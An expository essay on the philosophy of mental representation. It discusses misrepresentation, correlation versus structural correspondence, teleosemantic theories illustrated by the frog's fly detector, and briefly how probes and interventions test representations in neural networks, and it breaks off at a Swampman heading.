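# When a system's sensitivity to its own internal structure counts as representing the world

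## What it means for an internal state to represent

A representation stands for, or is about, something else. Sentences, maps and fuel gauges are everyday examples. Cognitive scientists hold that brains also contain representations, and computer scientists speak of representations in artificial neural networks. Both mean internal states that stand for things, usually outside the system, and that help produce its behavior. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes such states as central to explanations in cognitive science, though some researchers would leave them out.

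Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Many of their answers begin with structure, meaning the relations among inner states. For example, one pattern of brain activity may be very similar to a second and quite different from a third. Sometimes these relations both mirror relations among things in the world and affect the system's later processing. That alone doesn't show that the system represents the world through its inner structure, and it is hard to say what else is needed.

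### A map and a thermometer

In October 2012 the research ship *Southern Surveyor* passed a spot in the Coral Sea where Google Earth and several scientific data sets showed Sandy Island, 25 kilometres long and 5 wide. The crew saw open ocean, and the ship's instruments measured depths of at least about 1,300 metres along its track. In *Obituary*, Seton (2013) traces the island to a British admiralty chart of 1908, which recorded a whaling ship's 1876 sighting.

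That chart is a sheet of paper with ink on it, and it is about a stretch of sea northwest of New Caledonia. Philosophers call the physical item the *vehicle* and what it is about its *content*. The content determines when the vehicle is correct, which in this case is when an island of roughly that shape lies at roughly that place. No island does, so the chart *misrepresents* the sea. The ink would look exactly the same if the island existed, so whether the chart is right depends on something far away from the paper. It also depends on the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the belief that today is sunny is true partly because of the weather and partly because it is about sunshine and not, say, heat.

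A thermometer has a vehicle and a content too, and one reading shows where the content comes from. In 1922 an observer at El Azizia in Libya recorded 58 °C, which became the world record temperature. Ninety years later a World Meteorological Organization panel rejected it. According to Libya Herald's *Libya loses world's hottest place record* (2012), the panel thought it most likely that an inexperienced observer had read the wrong end of the instrument's recording pin, an error of about 7 °C. ASU News' *World's hottest temperature cools a bit* adds that the instrument was obsolete even in 1922.

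If the panel is right, the thermometer may have worked as it should, its pin moving with the heat. But nothing in the glass or the metal determines which of the pin's two ends gives the temperature. The people who make and use such instruments settle that by convention, which the observer apparently did not know.

Misrepresentation matters because it explains failure. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of a man who misses a train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. If his idea of the time is off by fifteen minutes, that also explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes late. Errors also spread in ways that their content explains. The phantom island got into a standard database of coastlines, which other scientists used to separate land from water before processing satellite measurements. Their sea-temperature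 maps then had a gap where the island was supposed to be. Seton reports that some people at first took gaps like this for independent evidence that the island was real.

### Content without an interpreter

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, and the modern debate about it goes back to Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that only minds have it. Maps and gauges look like counterexamples. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) sets out the usual defence of Brentano, which is that maps and gauges have only *derived* content, meaning content they have because of the content of their makers' and users' thoughts. Content that does not depend on other content in this way is *underived*, or original.

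Derived content cannot be the only kind. Suppose a state of someone's brain were about rain only because an interpreter took it to be about rain. That interpretation is itself a mental state with content, so it would need its own interpreter, and so on without end. Philosophers disagree about where underived content begins. Most look to thought, while Shea allows that one could reasonably start with public language in the case of beliefs and desires.

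If a part of the brain had to read and understand an inner map before the animal could act, that part would need inner representations too, and those would also need explaining. Shea argues that nothing inside the system needs to understand anything. Its parts react to one another's physical properties, much as the water levels do in Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water stands for money, but its physical properties determine how it flows. On this view, a state has its content because of how the whole arrangement of parts fits into its surroundings.

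Martínez uses tree rings to show how easily an account of representation can end up relying on an outside interpreter again. The number of rings in a stump can stand for the tree's age in years. A tree that has survived severe droughts and fires may have too few rings, but this counts as a misrepresentation only because the people who count rings took a tree in a normal climate as the standard. Nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. The same worry arises in neuroscience. If researchers decide which conditions count as the standard for a patch of visual cortex, they have said what its activity represents for researchers, which doesn't answer what it represents for the animal.

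The question is only about a state's content, which is separate from whether the system is conscious or understands anything. Shea sets consciousness aside because much processing that resembles reasoning happens without it, as when a walker adjusts each step to the path and the passers-by while thinking of something else. A state could have content, and be right or wrong, in a system that neither feels nor understands anything, and finding such a state would not be evidence that the system does either.

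### Varying with the world, mirroring it, and being of use

Three facts about an inner state are easy to run together.

An internal state may vary with something in the world. A fire in a house is more likely when there is smoke at a window, and a room is more likely to be hot when the column in its thermometer is high. This relation is *correlation*, and a state that correlates with a condition carries correlational information about it.

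A set of states may also mirror a set of things. On a map, for example, towns are farther apart if they are farther apart on the ground. This is *correspondence*, which informally means that relations among the vehicles match relations among the things. A thermometer has some correspondence too, because higher columns go with hotter rooms all the way up the scale, and this is one reason people confuse correspondence with correlation. But correspondence can occur without correlation. A doodle might match a coastline by pure luck, with no influence from the coastline.

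Another question is whether the system *uses* the information its states carry. In *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that researchers in the three fields often mean different things by "representation" because they disagree about whether the information must be usable or used. Some count any state that carries information. Others require the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages could read. The signals that leave the retina, for instance, contain the information needed to tell a cup from a shoe, but they need much more processing before it can be read off simply. Still others require that the state affect what the system does. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about direction.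 Experimenters can change the monkey's decision by interfering with one area, MT, and this is an important part of the case for saying that MT represents motion.

Neither correlation nor correspondence explains how a state can be wrong. Martínez shows the problem with a deliberately crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb may put a viewer into the same state. On this theory, the state represents the wall as either red or white under a red bulb. This is accurate in both cases, so the viewer has made no mistake. Correlation has the same problem, because the state correlates even better with this either-or condition than with red walls. Correspondence has other problems. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, points out that similarity is symmetric, so a coast resembles its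 map as much as the map resembles the coast, yet the coast does not represent the map. A set of inner states is also likely to resemble many outside things.

A system is structurally sensitive when its processing responds to relations among its own internal states. This sensitivity alone does not determine what those states represent, or whether they represent anything. Suppose a greenhouse has a thermometer in each of five rooms, and a controller that compares the columns in neighbouring rooms and opens the vent between them whenever one column is higher than the other. The controller responds to the relation *higher than* in the same way wherever it occurs, and it would be natural to say that this relation represents one room's being hotter than another. If the thermometers were disconnected from the rooms and their columns rose and fell at random, the controller would go on comparing columns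 and opening vents exactly as before, but its comparisons would no longer have anything to do with temperature.

Most theories meant to close this gap combine a relation to the world, which may be a correlation or a correspondence, with a function or use. Roughly, the system has a job to do, and the relation helps it do that job. The job sets a standard of success, which makes it possible for a state to be wrong.

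A state can correlate with something, be designed to do so, and affect what the system does, yet these conditions together may not be enough to make it a representation. Shea illustrates this with a rifle, an example he takes from the philosopher William Ramsey. The firing pin's movement correlates with the trigger's movement, as the designers intended, and sets off the cartridge. One could give the pin's movement the content that someone has pulled the trigger, but this adds nothing, because the causal chain from finger to bullet already explains everything the rifle does. Shea therefore requires a theory of content to show why, in the systems it covers, content explains behaviour better than the causal chain alone. He expects this where a system achieves results in its surroundings by dealing with distant things, and where it can succeed or fail at that.

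Egan thinks that even the best combination of function and relation does not determine content. She accepts that vehicles are real and that they track things in the world. But a visual state that tracks a cat also tracks the cat-shaped pattern on the retina, and in her view a scientist who says the state represents the cat has chosen the description that suits the explanation. Content is then a gloss on a theory that would work without it. This is a fair description of much of vision science, but it doesn't account for the scientists' own thoughts, which must already be about something if the gloss is to borrow from them. Shea holds that the facts about a system settle its content whether or not anyone explains it. The disagreement depends on whether function and relation narrow the candidate contents far enough, which only worked cases can show.

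### Looking inside an artificial network

Several of the most informative cases are artificial neural networks, because researchers can record and alter everything inside them. These networks consist of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its trainers want. Nobody decides in advance what the units in the middle layers should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether they stand for anything.

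A *language model* is a network of this kind that works on text. It takes in a passage and gives a probability to each piece of text (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece in a huge body of writing, and it produces text by adding one piece at a time.

If a layer has only two units, each pattern of activity is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a graph. With three units, each pattern is a point in three-dimensional space, and a layer with thousands of units works the same way in thousands of dimensions. This space is the layer's *activation space*, and the distances and directions between its points are relations among internal states. When researchers say that a network's activations form a line or a ring, they are describing internal structure that might correspond to something outside the network.

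To find out what information the points carry, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations. Most probes are linear. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, which for a two-class task amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the activation space. Baker and colleagues describe a network trained only to sort pictures of objects into categories. Linear probes could recover an object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output. The middle layers therefore held the information in an accessible format, even though the task did not require it. This does not show that the network used it, because the probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the network, and experiments have found information that a probe can decode but that has no effect on what the system does next.

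An *intervention* tests for that effect directly. The researcher changes an internal state, for example by pushing the activations to a different point in the space, and observes how the output changes. Neuroscientists do something similar, though less precisely, when they stimulate a face-selective region of the brain and the patient reports seeing something like a face. If an intervention on a language model changes its text in the way we would expect given the proposed content, that is much better evidence for that content than a successful probe. Still, Baker and colleagues caution that a causal role need not settle what a state is about. The greenhouse controller would open the vent if someone raised one of its columns by hand, even with its thermometers disconnected.

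## Pebbles and alarm calls, where a correspondence does no work

Shea gives correspondence an exact definition. Let V be a relation that can hold between vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation that can hold between things in the world. There is a *structural correspondence* between V and H if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

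V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

A function assigns exactly one thing to each vehicle, and it is "onto" if each thing is assigned to at least one vehicle. On a map drawn at one centimetre to the kilometre, f assigns a town to each dot. If V is the relation *less than 5 cm apart* and H is the relation *less than 5 km apart*, two dots stand in V exactly when their towns stand in H.

The mapping is an *isomorphism* if no two vehicles map to the same thing. Shea requires only a *homomorphism*, which drops this condition. A map could then have two dots for one town, but they would have to lie less than 5 cm apart, because a town is less than 5 km from itself.

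### Four tokens and four macaques

This definition puts no limit on what V and H may be. Mathematicians treat a relation between two items as a set of ordered pairs. *Taller than*, among people, is the set of all pairs in which the first person is taller than the second. Any other set of pairs is also a relation, even if its pairs have nothing in common. Shea calls this the thin notion of a relation, and it makes structural correspondences extremely easy to find.

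He illustrates this with macaques in a dominance hierarchy. Suppose there are four: Asha outranks Bela, Bela outranks Chip, and Chip outranks Dot, so that *outranks* holds of six pairs in all. Now take four objects from a pocket and assign them to the macaques by drawing lots:

- button → Chip
- coin → Asha
- key → Dot
- shell → Bela

A simple recipe gives a relation on the tokens that corresponds to *outranks*. For each ordered pair of tokens, look up the two macaques. If the first macaque outranks the second, put the pair of tokens into V, and otherwise leave it out. The result is

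V = {(coin, shell), (coin, button), (coin, key), (shell, button), (shell, key), (button, key)}.

V holds between two tokens exactly when *outranks* holds between their macaques, because the recipe included those pairs in V and no others. The contents of the pocket now mirror the troop's social order.

The recipe works for all 24 ways of assigning four tokens to four macaques. It also works for every other relation among the macaques, such as who grooms whom. Four animals give 16 ordered pairs, counting each animal paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible relations. A one-to-one mapping requires only that there be as many tokens as macaques.

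The same thing happens with operations, such as moving one place to the left. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, describes a music class in which children and their parents sit in a circle. Let I be the pairing that takes each child to an adult, and let m take each child to the child on the left. Then the operation g(y) = I(m(I⁻¹(y))) on the adults matches m. It goes from an adult to the paired child, moves one child to the left, and then goes to that child's adult. Such an operation exists even if we pair the children with adults at random, although it may then move between adults in no sensible order.

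Requiring g to be *moving left* among the adults as well is much more demanding. This will be true if each child sits beside the adult paired with it, and the match is then useful because someone who can see only the children can work out where the adults are. A match between two relations is therefore significant when we have picked out both beforehand, since it is trivial that some relation on one set matches a given relation on another.

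### Newman against Russell, and Goodman against resemblance

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman explained sameness of structure with a map of acquaintances, which has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, though a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance. But any collection of things has any given structure under some relation, provided it contains the right number of things. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things are in it.

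Russell might have replied that only real relations count. Newman considered this reply, and defined a "fictitious" relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. V on the pocket tokens is fictitious in this sense. But real relations are nearly as easy to find. Newman imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a fictitious relation linking a to each of the others. *Named by letters of different alphabets* is a real relation that produces the same structure. The same method works on the tokens. If we label each one with the right macaque's name, V becomes the alphabetical order of the labels.

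Russell's defender would then have to call some real relations important and others trivial. Newman saw no possible criterion for this, because we would know only which things each relation connects. A theory of content is in a better position, because researchers can examine the vehicles to find out which of their relations have effects and whether those effects matter to what the system does.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked resemblance of every kind in a 1970 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). One ten-cent coin closely resembles another but is not a picture of it, and two prints from the same negative are not pictures of each other. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because if every set of things counts as a property, any two things share as many properties as any other two. In a world of three objects, any two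 belong together to two sets, the pair and the whole trio. In a world of n objects, any two belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² sets.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson connects this kind of result with Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling". He calls it absurd to conclude that everything resembles everything else to the same degree, and considers, as one way to avoid this, a sparse conception of properties, on which only some predicates pick out genuine properties. Goodman thought instead that the importance of a shared property depends on who is comparing and why. For example, a pilot cares about a suitcase's weight, while its owner cares about where it is going. That seems right for suitcases, but it would be awkward for a theory of inner representation, because if an animal's brain states resembled the world only relative to an observer's interests,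 their content would once again depend on an outside interpreter.

### What a survey achieves

Shea makes the same point with the Survey of India, which took years to map the country for its colonial rulers. Under certain mappings, the pebbles lying haphazardly on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers. If such a correspondence were all that a map required, nobody would have needed the survey.

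Suppose an official wanted to use the pebbles to find out which towns lie within a day's march of each other. He would need a key that assigned a pebble to each town, and a list of the pairs of pebbles that stand in the corresponding relation. A hundred towns make 4,950 pairs, and each would need its own entry. Nobody could write that list without already knowing which towns are that close, and once the official had it, he would no longer need the pebbles.

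With a map, he can work out the distance between any two towns using a ruler and a single rule, the scale, even if no surveyor measured that distance directly. In Shea's account, the Survey produced an object in which a relation its users could easily perceive, separation on paper, corresponded to one that mattered to them, distance on the ground. The pebbles are also separated by distances, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if those matched the distances between India's towns.

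### Calls that nobody compares and colours without effects

Part of the trouble with the pebbles is that the matching relation is so artificial. Shea's example of vervet monkeys suggests that a relation's effects matter more than how natural it is. Vervets have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Other vervets look up when they hear the eagle call, run into trees at the leopard call and look down at the snake call. They rely on the correlation between each call and one kind of danger.

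The mapping from calls to predators also preserves many relations. Shea arbitrarily picks one based on how high off the ground the predators usually are. Eagles are higher than leopards, which are higher than snakes. The matching relation on the calls consists of three pairs: (eagle call, leopard call), (leopard call, snake call) and (eagle call, snake call). This relation has a structural correspondence with *higher than*. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to the sound of that call without comparing it to the others. The relation between the calls has no effect on what the monkey does, so Shea concludes that it represents nothing.

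This would be true even if the relation were a natural one. If the eagle call had the highest pitch and the snake call the lowest, *higher in pitch* would correspond to *higher off the ground*, but the monkeys would not use this correspondence as long as they reacted to each call separately. They would begin to use it if, after hearing two calls in a row, they searched above the first predator when the second call was higher in pitch and below it when the second call was lower.

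Neurons can also stand in relations that make no difference to processing. Suppose the cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, happened to be coloured so that darker cells corresponded to places farther north. *Darker than* is a real physical relation, and *farther north than* might matter a great deal to a rat looking for food. But a cell's colour doesn't affect the activity of other cells, so a harmless dye that turned them all the same shade would leave the rat's behaviour unchanged.

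It is not always obvious whether a relation between neurons has effects. In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the retina lie near one another, so the layout of the cells corresponds to the layout of the retina. Researchers still debate the significance of this arrangement, and Shea notes that much of the debate is about whether later processing is sensitive to where the cells are. If later processing depends only on how the cells are connected, their layout is as irrelevant to content as the colour of the cell bodies.

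### How resemblance theories limited the choice

Several philosophers and psychologists nevertheless built theories of representation on correspondence, and they had different ways of making it less liberal.

O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, looked for a kind of resemblance that brains could plausibly have. A thought about a red ball is neither red nor round, but a set of brain states can share a pattern of relations with a set of things without sharing any of their other properties. This is *second-order resemblance*. To keep it from being trivial, O'Brien and Opie required the relations among the vehicles to be physical. That rules out V on the unlabelled pocket tokens and makes the resemblance a fact about the brain, independent of anyone's interpretation. It doesn't rule out the colours of cells, which are also physical, so the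 theory has to rely on how the vehicles affect behaviour to exclude those.

Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that structural representations are important because we can reason about them directly and draw conclusions about what they depict, as an engineer does with a scale model. This explains why the pebbles fail as a representation of India, since nobody could learn anything about India by reasoning about them. His account is harder to apply to a model in a rat's head, because the rat has no inner reasoner who knows what the model represents.

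*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* traces nearly all current notions of structural representation to Robert Cummins and Randy Gallistel. Both had in mind a mapping that preserves operations as well as relations.

In a 1996 book, Cummins accepted much of the liberality. He held that a structure represents whatever it is isomorphic to, and he explained error with the idea of a *target*, the thing the system is supposed to be representing on a given occasion. An error is a mismatch between the structure and its target. This account of error is clear, but the target depends on the system's function, so the structure's connection to one thing in particular comes mostly from that function.

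Gallistel's 1990 theory is closer to Shea's and partly inspired it. Gallistel required a "functioning" isomorphism, one that the brain exploits to solve problems in one domain with operations that belong to another. He also wanted it to be rich, with many operations on each side. Richness alone doesn't exclude useless correspondences, because the recipe for the pocket tokens can carry over any number of relations and operations. Requiring the isomorphism to function excludes more of them, but Shea thinks Gallistel applied this requirement too generously. Gallistel counted written numerals, which have no physical order matching the order of the weights they record, on the grounds that an interpretive code supplies the order. Shea objects that this would let in a mere look-up table, a device that stores a separate reaction for each symbol, because we can always arrange symbols by the reactions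 they cause. We could order the vervets' eagle and snake calls by height in the same way, since the monkeys look up at one and down at the other, but the monkeys don't use that order.

Mauricio Suárez drew a more sceptical conclusion about models in science. In *Scientific representation* he argues that isomorphism is a common means of representing but not what representation consists in, and that any theory that leaves out scientists' purposes will fail. Shea accepts that in some cases convention alone makes something a representation. Someone could print a list of names and stipulate that larger type stands for greater height. If the list is accurate, the type sizes correspond to people's heights, but they represent those heights because of the stipulation.

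Another remedy is to allow only natural relations, such as distance or weight, on both sides of the correspondence. Shea proposed something close to this in 2013, using his map of Oxford as an example. By 2018 he thought that requiring naturalness on both sides was too demanding, and that any restriction needed a principled reason. His example of a child learning to count suggests why naturalness is the wrong test. The sounds "one", "two" and "three" have no natural order. But once a child has learned them by rote, thinking of one word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use this relation to reason about numbers. If we called this learned association natural, "natural" would mean little more than that the relation has effects in the child's head.

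Shea instead places a restriction on each side of the correspondence. The relation among the vehicles must systematically affect processing, and the relation in the world must matter to what the system does. He had already argued for the main idea in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), that an isomorphism can contribute to content only if the system uses it, and so only if the system *can* use it.

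The usual definition of structural representation now includes use. Artiga (2026) describes a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between vehicles and a target domain to accomplish a task. He doubts that the concept, on any interpretation, can play the role recent writers have given it. The definition depends on what we mean by "use" and "task". A gardener who makes a path out of the pebbles from Horse Guards Parade uses things that correspond to India without using the correspondence. He has a task because he wants a path, but nobody gives a rat's brain its tasks in this way, so they must come from somewhere else.

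## The frog's fly detector and the duplicate with no history

Natural selection is the obvious source of tasks for an animal's brain. A heart has the job of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by doing so, and a diseased heart that pumps badly still has this job. Philosophers call a theory *teleosemantic* if it grounds content in functions, usually ones that come from selection or learning. They have debated these theories mostly through the example of how a frog catches flies.

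The frog example comes from work that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. In Shea's simplified version, the frog's eye contains an array of retinal ganglion cells that send signals towards the brain. When a cell's activity crosses a threshold, the frog's tongue darts to a place specific to that cell. The cells inhibit one another, so only one crosses the threshold at a time. R is the firing of the cell for the place (x, y, z). When a fly passes through that place, light from the fly and its surroundings casts a pattern of light and shade on the retina. R occurs, the tongue shoots out, and the frog swallows the fly, whose nutrients help it survive and perhaps have more offspring. The frog will also snap at a dark pellet moving on the end of a fine wire.

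If R represents anything, it does so as a *detector*, a state that some condition reliably switches on. We can therefore use the frog to examine functions before adding structure.

### Four things R could represent

R might be about the pattern on the retina, a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food. Which of these R is about determines when the frog is making a mistake. The table shows whether R would be right or wrong on four occasions, one of which involves a small, dark, edible moth.

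| R represents | A fly | A pellet | A moth | A trick of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pattern on the retina | right | right | right | right |
| a small dark moving thing | right | right | right | wrong |
| a fly | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| food | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Correlation can't settle which condition R represents, because R makes all four more probable. Shea separates three difficulties. One is the *distality problem* of saying which stage of the causal chain R is about. It could be the retina, the object in the air, or something that comes after R, such as the movement of the tongue or the digestion of the meal.

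Even if R is about the object in the air, the *specificity problem* is to say which of the object's properties R represents. The object is small and dark, it is a fly, and it is good to eat. Teleosemantic theories make this problem worse in one respect, because a tongue strike helps the frog only if many other things are true, such as that the prey is not poisonous, no predator is watching, and gravity is normal.

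The *disjunction problem* is the one that the red wall and the hidden red bulb raised, since we can join any two candidates with "or" to make another. Suppose that flies cause 80 of every 100 firings and pellets cause 15. Given R, the probability of a fly is 0.80, but the probability of a fly or a pellet is 0.95. In general,

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R).

If the best correlation fixed the content, a frog that snapped at a pellet would therefore be making no mistake.

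### Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Neander

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries information about a property only if the two go together as a matter of law. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains why such a signal can never be wrong. If the probability of a fly given the signal is 1, the signal never occurs without a fly. Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which makes error possible. Shea counts this among the theories that tie content to whatever explains successful behaviour, which for the frog would be the presence of prey. But R indicated prey to the frog's ancestors by indicating small dark moving things, and it indicated those by indicating a pattern on the retina. Without a further rule, R could have the function of indicating any of the three.

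Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that uses the signal. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) describes hers as a theory of senders and receivers adapted to each other. The receiver performs its function by reacting to the signal, and the signal represents the condition that explains how such reactions succeeded in the past. In the frog, the receiver is the apparatus that catches and eats prey. Its strikes contributed to survival when they brought in food, and a dark pattern on the retina with no food behind it provided no nourishment, so R represents food at (x, y, z). Successful strikes also required normal gravity, but this was equally true for every cell in the array, and Millikan includes only conditions specific to the particular signal.

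On this view, a signal can be wrong most of the time even though the system that produces it is working well. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of the vervets' eagle call. Suppose that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A false alarm only makes a monkey glance upwards, while a missed eagle may kill it, so selection could favour calling on the slightest evidence. The call would still represent eagles, because only calls made when a real eagle is nearby bring any benefit. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do. If the benefit of catching a fly were twenty times the loss from a wasted snap, a frog would do best to snap whenever the chance of a fly was above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

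Papineau's own theory resembles Millikan's. It holds that if a consumer reacts to R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. The content therefore depends on how we describe the consumer's end. To choose a description, Papineau borrows Karen Neander's view that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that the part itself should produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood; if the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, a frog with a diseased stomach might get no nourishment from a fly, but its tongue would have performed its function. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Papineau therefore takes the function of the snapping system to be catching insects, and says that the signal represents a flying insect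 in a certain location.

Neander herself reaches a different conclusion, because she thinks that a sensory state represents what it has the function of responding to. Its content must therefore be a cause that the animal can discriminate, which for the frog is something small, dark and moving. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its detection mechanism has not malfunctioned, so Neander concludes that the mechanism has made no error. She supports her theory with a detailed review of research on how toads catch prey. The pattern on the retina also causes the response, so she needs an additional principle to explain why the state represents the object in the world rather than that pattern.

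Paul Pietroski invented a case that favours views like Neander's. His *kimus* are creatures attracted to the red of the sun, so they climb hills at dusk and escape the *snorfs*, predators that hunt only in the valleys. If content depends on what made the behaviour useful, a kimu's visual state represents the direction that is free of snorfs, although no living kimu has ever been affected by a snorf. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents redness. Shea doesn't trust this intuition, which he suspects comes from imagining that kimus consciously see red. For a creature as simple as the frog, he accepts that the state would represent the snorf-free direction.

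In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte also distrusts intuitions. He proposes testing each theory by whether the contents it assigns fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that Millikan's fails. Shea uses a similar test but gets a result closer to Millikan's, because he wants content to explain success and failure. Neander's content, "small, dark and moving", helps explain how a toad picks out its prey. But suppose the toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not flies, and goes hungry. On Neander's theory, its states are still correct, so their content does not explain why it fails. This is a good reason to prefer "fly" or "food" if content is supposed to explain such failures, as the phantom island on the chart explained the gap in the temperature maps.

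Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that any of these theories accounts for content. They accept that selection can give a state the job of guiding responses to flies, but they deny that such a state can be true or false. They also think content requires representing a thing under a particular description, which biology cannot supply. Mann and Pain reply with the example of headlights that switch on when a sensor registers that it is getting dark. If the sensor signals darkness at noon, the signal fails to match the condition it is supposed to match, which explains why the lights are on at the wrong time. Mann and Pain think this is enough for the signal to be false, and that Millikan's theory doesn't need descriptions. This is a minimal standard for truth and falsity, but it is the one at issue in the question about the frog.

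### Robust outcomes and what stabilises them

Shea's account of functions is stricter than Millikan's in one way and looser in another. He calls the functions that matter for content *task functions*, and an outcome must meet two conditions to count as one.

It must first be *robust*. This means that the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs, and in a range of external conditions that affect whether it succeeds. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder may start from several places, lose its balance in the wind and recover, and still reach the nuts. In one experiment, people reached for a target that the experimenters secretly moved during a quick eye movement, and their hands still adjusted course. A ball that shakes itself constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this doesn't count because the ball isn't responding to any input.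 The inputs must also differ by more than a trivial amount. Temperatures of 20 °C and 20.5 °C count as one kind of input to a device, whereas warmth and brighter light count as two.

Shea's rifle lacks robustness because every shot comes about in the same way. When a squirrel reaches the same nuts by many routes, explaining each route separately would miss what the routes have in common.

The outcome must also be *stabilised*, meaning that its past effects help explain why the system produces it now. Larry Wright defined functions in roughly this way in 1973, but his definition is too broad. A small rock in a stream may hold up a larger rock that keeps it in place, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. Neither effect is a function in the sense Shea needs, so he lists three processes, any one of which is enough to stabilise an outcome.

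One process is natural selection, as when catching flies helped earlier frogs to leave descendants. Another is contribution to the persistence of an individual organism. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects that a harmful chemical is becoming more concentrated, then tumbles into a new, random direction. This often gets it away from danger, which partly explains why the bacterium has survived and can tumble again. The remaining process is learning from feedback. A child who claps and sees a parent smile is more likely to clap again, so making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping, regardless of how hands evolved.

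The three processes usually work together. When a mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden, selection, survival and learning all help explain why. But a behaviour can also get its function from one process without the others. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever acquires a function through learning, although it does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction. Males of some small Australian marsupials put so much into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Mating has an evolutionary function for them but contributes nothing to their survival.

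Shea's definition can now be stated exactly. An output F is a task function of a system S if and only if

- F is a robust outcome of S, and
- either F is stabilised in one of these three ways, or someone designed S to produce F.

Shea leaves design out of his explanation of underived content because a designer's intentions already have content. Whether training an artificial network counts as learning in the relevant sense is a separate question.

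Catching a fly at (x, y, z) meets both conditions, since the frog does it from different starting positions and despite disturbances, and selection has plausibly stabilised it. This already rules out some candidates. Jerry Fodor argued that if all the small dark things in the frog's past were flies, selection could not distinguish between catching flies and catching small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that the size and colour of the things frogs ate did not nourish them, even if everything that nourished them was small and dark.

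Shea then asks which of R's correlations explains how the frog achieves this outcome. R correlates with a pattern on the retina, perhaps more tightly than with flies, but that correlation helps explain the frog's success only because the pattern itself correlates with flies. Shea calls such an explanation *mediated*, and he takes R to represent the condition whose correlation with R explains success without relying on a further correlation. On his account, R therefore represents the fly rather than the retinal pattern, and the fly need not cause R. If R responded to patches of light on the ground where prey usually landed a moment later, it would still represent prey.

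The same requirement rules out most disjunctive contents. If a frog's ancestors ate three species of fly, each species contributed to their survival, but "species 1 or species 2 or species 3" is a poor explanation of why R correlates with anything. "Fly" is a better one. It is also more informative than "object worth eating", because frogs have other mechanisms for catching other kinds of food, and a content that applied equally to all these mechanisms would hide their differences.

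Shea tests his account against a different frog, which lays its eggs in small pools of water. In its rainforest, nearly all such pools are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the plants' look, smell and usual location. Shea says the frog represents water, because eggs laid in a pool outside a pitcher plant would do just as well. Some theories would instead say it represents the plant, because the plant explains why the cues go together.

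Shea's account doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", so he says only that R represents something *flyish* at (x, y, z). He argues that a mechanism this simple cannot support a finer distinction, and that the vagueness is in the frog rather than in the theory. Shea can answer Egan, who holds that content is only a gloss, with a principled reason to exclude the retina, but only if we ascribe content to explain why the frog succeeds. Neander ascribes content for a different purpose and reaches a different answer.

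### Swampman

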